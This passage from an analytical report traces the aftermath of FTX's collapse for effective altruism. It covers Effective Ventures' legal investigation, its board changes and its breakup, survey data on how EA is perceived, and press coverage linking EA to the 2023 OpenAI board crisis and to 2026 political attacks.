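The long silence also did damage. MacAskill said he had a post ready in March 2023, the month TIME's article appeared, but that Mintz thought it might influence other witnesses and came close to threatening to resign if he published it. EV had also restricted what its staff and trustees could say about FTX. Some members thought this was simply good legal advice. Another replied that few people outside EA would believe in its innocence without evidence, and that the main public evidence, TIME's article, suggested otherwise.

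### What the investigators examined

Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. EV announced that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees, knew about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. EV declined to publish further details because doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections.

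That conclusion clears EV's people of a different accusation from the one TIME made. TIME had accused leaders of supporting Bankman-Fried even though they had heard he was dishonest, and EV released no findings on this. EV hired Mintz mainly to prepare for possible lawsuits, to satisfy the regulator, and to learn whether anyone at EV had done wrong and should lose influence.

Some members wanted a broader public inquiry. Ryan Carey argued that EA had contributed to the fraud by supplying FTX with staff, early money, a good reputation and an extreme version of its own ideas. Zachary Robinson, who ran EV's American charity from January 2023, doubted that another inquiry would work. He thought sceptics would not trust an investigator from inside EA, while an outsider would struggle to understand the community. He also thought the people who knew most had legal reasons to keep quiet, or would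 talk only if the findings were vague and anonymous. He added that anyone with information was free to publish it, but if fear of lawsuits would stop people talking to an investigator, it would presumably stop them publishing too.

The Charity Commission had the narrower task of examining whether the trustees of the British charity had protected its money, and how they had governed the charity and handled conflicts of interest. After the collapse, the trustees had quickly set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity held from FTX, and had sought clearance from the National Crime Agency so that handling the money would not be an offence. The charity later paid back about $4.2 million in a settlement. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently.

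The Commission was less satisfied with how the trustees had run the charity before the crisis. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict of interest, and the charity had not kept to its own financial policies as its income grew. The Commission's report does not mention the 2018 warnings, so its good opinion of the trustees' conduct after November 2022 is not a judgement on how MacAskill and Beckstead handled those warnings. Bankman-Fried had also sat on the board of the American charity, not the British one.

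### New trustees, new rules and the end of EV

EV later replaced every member of both boards. The table lists the main changes and the reasons that EV or the people involved gave at the time or later.

| When | Change | Stated reason | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | New trustees of the British charity must disclose possible conflicts of interest | None given | Neither FTX nor TIME |
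| November 2022 | MacAskill and Beckstead withdraw from FTX business (recusal) | Their roles at FTX's charities | FTX |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | Each charity appoints an interim chief executive | Boards were too slow to run the charities themselves | FTX |
| December 2022 | The two charities clarify their independence from each other | Legal compliance | FTX, indirectly |
| February 2023 | Cotton-Barratt resigns; EV later revises its misconduct policies | Complaints about his behaviour | The misconduct case |
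| April 2023 | Rebecca Kagan leaves the American board | Disagreement with the boards' strategy | Neither FTX nor TIME |
| August 2023 | Beckstead leaves both boards | Recusal left him too little to do | FTX |
| After Beckstead | MacAskill leaves the British board | The same | FTX |
| After the collapse | Stricter donor checks | Harm from taking FTX's money | FTX |
| After the collapse | Regular conflict-of-interest reporting | Weak earlier rules, including over FTX ties | FTX, in part |
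| From late 2023 | EV begins turning its projects into separate organisations | Shared risks and differing needs | FTX, in part |

None of these explanations attributes the changes to the warnings report, and several of the changes came before it. If the report contributed to any of them, the trustees' departures are the most plausible case. After it was published, some Forum members called for MacAskill and Beckstead to leave, and one argued that MacAskill should go but that Beckstead had shown enough competence to stay. EV's announcement, *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), gave only his recusal as a reason. The recusal had kept him out of many other decisions too, because FTX's collapse affected so much of EV's work.

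One commenter asked why, in that case, he had taken nine months to leave, when nothing about his recusal seemed to have changed. Recruitment partly explains the delay, at least for MacAskill, who had announced months earlier that he would leave and had planned to wait for new trustees. Finding them took longer than EV expected, so he left anyway. The article may have hastened both departures, but even without it both men had good reason to leave, because they were recused from so much of their boards' work.

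The earlier boards had leaned towards people who knew philosophy and EA. EV now looked for more operational experience and made integrity an explicit requirement. It checked candidates' references and social media, and asked the Community Health team about them. Trustees had to declare conflicts of interest before each vote. Robinson worried slightly that trustees were recusing themselves too often.

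The new donor checks come closest to what TIME's sources had wanted. CEA already had a policy from 2021. According to Semafor, it had hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year, after US prosecutors charged another crypto donor, Ben Delo. EV's newer process covers donations above $50,000, so the formal threshold rose. More importantly, EV became readier to turn down a donor based on a judgement of character, without evidence of a crime. The Alameda managers had offered this kind of information in 2018. Robinson still thought the new checks would probably have missed the fraud. The screening software mostly finds people who are already in legal trouble, and catching FTX would have taken at least an expert audit.

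In late 2023 EV's boards decided to break it up. Most projects wanted to leave, and each was exposed to the others' lawsuits and debts. In 2022, some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but never paid, so they were in effect spending the whole charity's money. In mid-2022 EV had a single in-house lawyer. Its boards had begun discussing reforms before FTX collapsed, but had done little about them.

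MacAskill came to a similar view of his own position. He had been EA's best-known advocate while also serving as a trustee of EV and an adviser to the Future Fund, and after the collapse those two roles made it hard for him to advocate for EA. He wished he had started building a larger board and left it as early as 2017 or 2018. EV also found it hard to separate roles. Robinson became head of CEA while remaining chief executive of the American charity, with reduced duties. He said that two people should ideally hold the posts, but a long search had failed to find a replacement.

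## Press coverage of EA and of AI safety figures, 2023 to 2026

Journalists who wrote about EA after the two TIME reports mostly brought up FTX. If the reports changed how they wrote about EA, their articles should mention the harassment allegations or the early warnings about Bankman-Fried, or at least credit TIME. The article most likely to have followed TIME's lead is a long Bloomberg feature, published on 7 March 2023, about people in the Bay Area who worry that AI will destroy humanity.

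### Bloomberg's feature

Bloomberg interviewed eight women, who said that harassment and abuse were distressingly common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five women alleged assault or other sexual misconduct. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Sonia Joseph, the two women TIME had named and written about at length, appear in the Bloomberg feature and describe much the same experiences as they did in TIME.

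Much of the rest was new and came from Bloomberg's own reporting, though it used some of the same sources as TIME. Bloomberg described a 2018 case at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), where two people accused a volunteer of abusing them. A CFAR committee had looked into earlier claims against him, largely cleared him and called him "an ally". After an outcry, CFAR apologised, disbanded the committee and barred him from its events. The feature also covered researchers who said their fear of an AI apocalypse had contributed to their psychotic breaks. TIME's article may have made a few women more willing to talk to Bloomberg, but features like this usually take more than a month, so most of the work had probably begun before 3 February.

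Bloomberg also gave AI much more attention than TIME had. Its article came closest of any in early 2023 to making sexual misconduct a story about AI safety. It argued that the fear of extinction helped to excuse abuse, because allegations seemed minor to people who compared them with the end of the world. One woman said she lost job offers and conference talks after confronting a prominent AI researcher, and that others told her such allegations were holding back AI safety.

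EA Forum members argued over whether Bloomberg's coverage was fair. One, who lived in a Bay Area group house, complained that it gave few dates, which made old incidents seem ongoing, and left out that some of the accused were no longer welcome at community events. Another replied that the named cases would make the community look better than it was, because women whose community had backed them could be identified more safely than women who had faced retaliation. Both points seem right. The missing dates make the coverage a less reliable guide to the present, but the few cases readers recognised can't show how the others ended.

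### What the surveys measured

Few Americans know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When people had to explain the term, the estimate fell to 1–2%. Of those who did know about EA, 65–70% thought well of it and 20–28% thought badly of it.

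Only about 1% of the sample, perhaps 50 or 60 people, passed the strictest test of awareness of EA. Among them, those who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower, at 4.4 on average compared with 5.6 for the rest. Hearing about FTX may have lowered their opinion of EA, but the group is small, and people who remember FTX may differ from the rest in other ways. Rethink Priorities reported no such comparison for the harassment allegations.

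The earlier public surveys have the same gap. A round-up from June 2023, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, listed "other recent community situations" among the factors that nobody had tested. When a reader asked whether anyone planned to test them, the reply was that no such plans were known, and that the other scandals would barely register because FTX had received so much more coverage. In a survey of students, only 13 of the 233 who had come across EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA was or where they had heard of it. That survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so it could hardly have picked up the misconduct report.

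Members of the movement had stronger feelings, and much of the damage predated TIME's reports. Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed the community in December 2022 and found that around half of respondents had concerns about EA's central organisations, leaders or norms. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. Among 951 people who rated their satisfaction before and after FTX's collapse, 43% gave a lower score the second time and 4% a higher one, although most of the lower scores fell by one point out of ten.

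A follow-up survey a year later, between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, comes closest to separating the effect of misconduct from that of FTX. Average satisfaction among its 398 respondents was 6.77, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. Both TIME reports appeared between the two surveys, but Bankman-Fried's trial and the OpenAI board crisis also happened in that period, so the further drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

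Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% (about 40 people) cited FTX as a very important reason, 4% (about 12) cited OpenAI and 3% (about 9) cited scandals involving harassment. More people (22%) objected to how EA ranks causes, which was unrelated to the scandals.

The 3% is probably too low a measure of how much harassment mattered to members. At the time of the survey, the misconduct report was ten months old and the OpenAI crisis only a few weeks old. The researchers also counted complaints about sexism, and about how the community responded to it, in a separate diversity and inclusion category, which 19% gave as a very important reason. On the other hand, some respondents came through a Forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, which would tend to attract people who cared about the subject. The warnings report had no category of its own, so anger at leaders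 for ignoring warnings would have been counted under FTX or leadership.

The next full EA Survey, in 2024, found average satisfaction of 7.11, hardly different from 7.16 in 2022. About 1,850 people took part, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Men averaged 7.24 and everyone else 6.88. This gap might have widened if the misconduct report had turned women in particular against the movement, but it was almost the same as in the previous survey. That is only weak evidence that the report had little effect, because women who left over it would not be answering EA surveys.

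### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* lists the six directors as Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI safety researcher Helen Toner and the robotics engineer Tasha McCauley. The last four removed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and he returned within days.

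Reporters could link the OpenAI board to EA through Toner and McCauley. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Columbia Journalism Review noted that people saw her as a leading figure in the movement. McCauley had been a trustee of EV's British charity and had signed its February 2023 statement on Owen Cotton-Barratt. Before Altman's dismissal, an OpenAI spokesman had told the news site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists". The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* quoted this statement, which is hard to reconcile with McCauley's role at EV.

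Many outlets blamed EA for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The Daily Beast attributed it to an ideology that each of the four directors who removed him seemed to share to some degree. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, an article republished by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, traced the board's worries about safety to EA's influence in Silicon Valley. Semafor wrote that three of the six directors had deep ties to EA, and that the movement's followers were better on message boards than in boardrooms. After The Wall Street Journal also connected EA with the chaos, OpenAI replied that effective altruism was not one of its values.

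The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed Semafor's count in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Semafor had counted D'Angelo as the third director because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company and voiced similar fears about AI. Lovely found Toner's name on the EA Forum 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. He also pointed out that Semafor had cited Bankman-Fried as a warning about effective altruists without disclosing that Bankman-Fried had been its largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

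Later statements by those involved also don't fit the simple story that the board dismissed Altman over AI safety. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, from December 2023, reported that Toner denied dismissing him over his attitude to safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, said the board had not acted on any specific disagreement about safety. Toner had more of an interest than Shear in playing down the ideological explanation. The New York Times reported that Sutskever feared Altman was neglecting the technology's dangers and also resented his own reduced role. Sutskever soon said he deeply regretted taking part.

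By then the explanation was widely accepted. Quillette said it was unfair to blame EA for the mess but called 2023 "one long PR disaster for the movement", referring to FTX and OpenAI. It directed readers to the blog Astral Codex Ten for a summary of EA's achievements. Scott Alexander had published a defence of the movement there in November.

Critics were also calling EA a cult by this time. Spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) gave as part of its evidence that some members lived together or had started businesses together. TIME had described the same overlap of homes and jobs as a danger to women. Spiked took the detail from The Wall Street Journal and used it to argue that policymakers should stop listening to effective altruists about AI. TIME may have helped make these living arrangements a familiar subject, but Spiked's argument doesn't depend on TIME's reporting.

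### The attacks of 2026

By September 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking EA by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called EA's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argued that the administration attacked EA mainly to discredit worries about AI in general, because it wanted to avoid regulation that might help China catch up or upset the stock market. The movement was also an easy target for a Republican government, since about 70% of its members lean left.

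Hegseth probably had Anthropic in mind. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused Pentagon demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in EA's early days but now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who also works there and remains a prominent effective altruist. These details come from *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. AFP did not say when or why Amodei stepped back. Anthropic sells to governments and was about to list its shares, so it had plenty of reasons unrelated to TIME to keep its distance from EA. Business leaders in AI were already doing so in late 2023, after the OpenAI crisis.

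AFP also quoted some of the attacks on EA. The New York Post had called it a "wacky cult", the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and a White House memo had accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, placed groups tied to EA in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher rules. These complaints are about strange priorities and political influence, not how the movement treats women. The Post or other hostile outlets may have raised that subject elsewhere, but it evidently wasn't the main criticism.

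AFP wrote that EA had grown steadily until 2022, when the collapse of FTX badly damaged it. It quoted CEA's Zachary Robinson as saying that things were looking up after several difficult years. Robinson apologized over harassment at CEA in the same year as AFP's report, but the report doesn't mention the apology.

Popular culture has also focused on the fraud. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research. The economist Scharpf (2026) used the two events in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* to argue that EA had repackaged the work of development economists and provided cover for reckless money-making.

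### Five articles compared

The table records what five articles about EA mention. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), published three days after Sam Altman's dismissal, compared OpenAI with Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. The sample can't show how common any theme was in the press as a whole, because it is small and hand-picked, two of the five articles appeared in Fortune, and none dates from 2024 or 2025.

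| Article | Date | FTX or Bankman-Fried | Misconduct allegations | Ignored warnings | TIME by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | November 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obsolete | November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, crediting Semafor | No |
| Quillette | December 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| eNCA (AFP) | November 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scharpf | December 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

Several of these writers did not use TIME's reporting where it was clearly relevant. Quillette discussed MacAskill and Karnofsky at length, and defended the movement over FTX by quoting their arguments against doing harm for good ends. TIME had reported nine months earlier that people had warned both men about Bankman-Fried, which bears directly on that defence. AFP introduced Karnofsky a few paragraphs before discussing FTX but didn't connect the two. The three 2023 articles could have linked the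 misconduct case to OpenAI's board through McCauley, but none did.

Quillette did quote a different TIME piece, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the magazine published two weeks after the warnings report. Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. His essay was more useful to a critic of EA's views on AI than anything in Alter's reporting.

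Lovely wrote the only article that mentions the warnings to CEA, and used them partly in EA's favour. Lovely recalled the 2018 walkout at Alameda and called the OpenAI affair "almost inverted", because this time EA was being blamed for trying to remove a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted.

A writer can be influenced by a story without citing it. After Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023, the New Statesman (2023) asked of MacAskill, "how much did he know?" The warnings report centred on that question, which TIME had done more than anyone to document. But Semafor and The New Yorker had raised it in 2022, and a fraud conviction would have prompted it anyway.

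Reporters also have a simpler reason to mention FTX rather than other controversies. In the 2025 survey, 20% of Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, many times the share who could explain effective altruism. A reporter with one sentence to explain why the movement is controversial will naturally choose the scandal readers already know.
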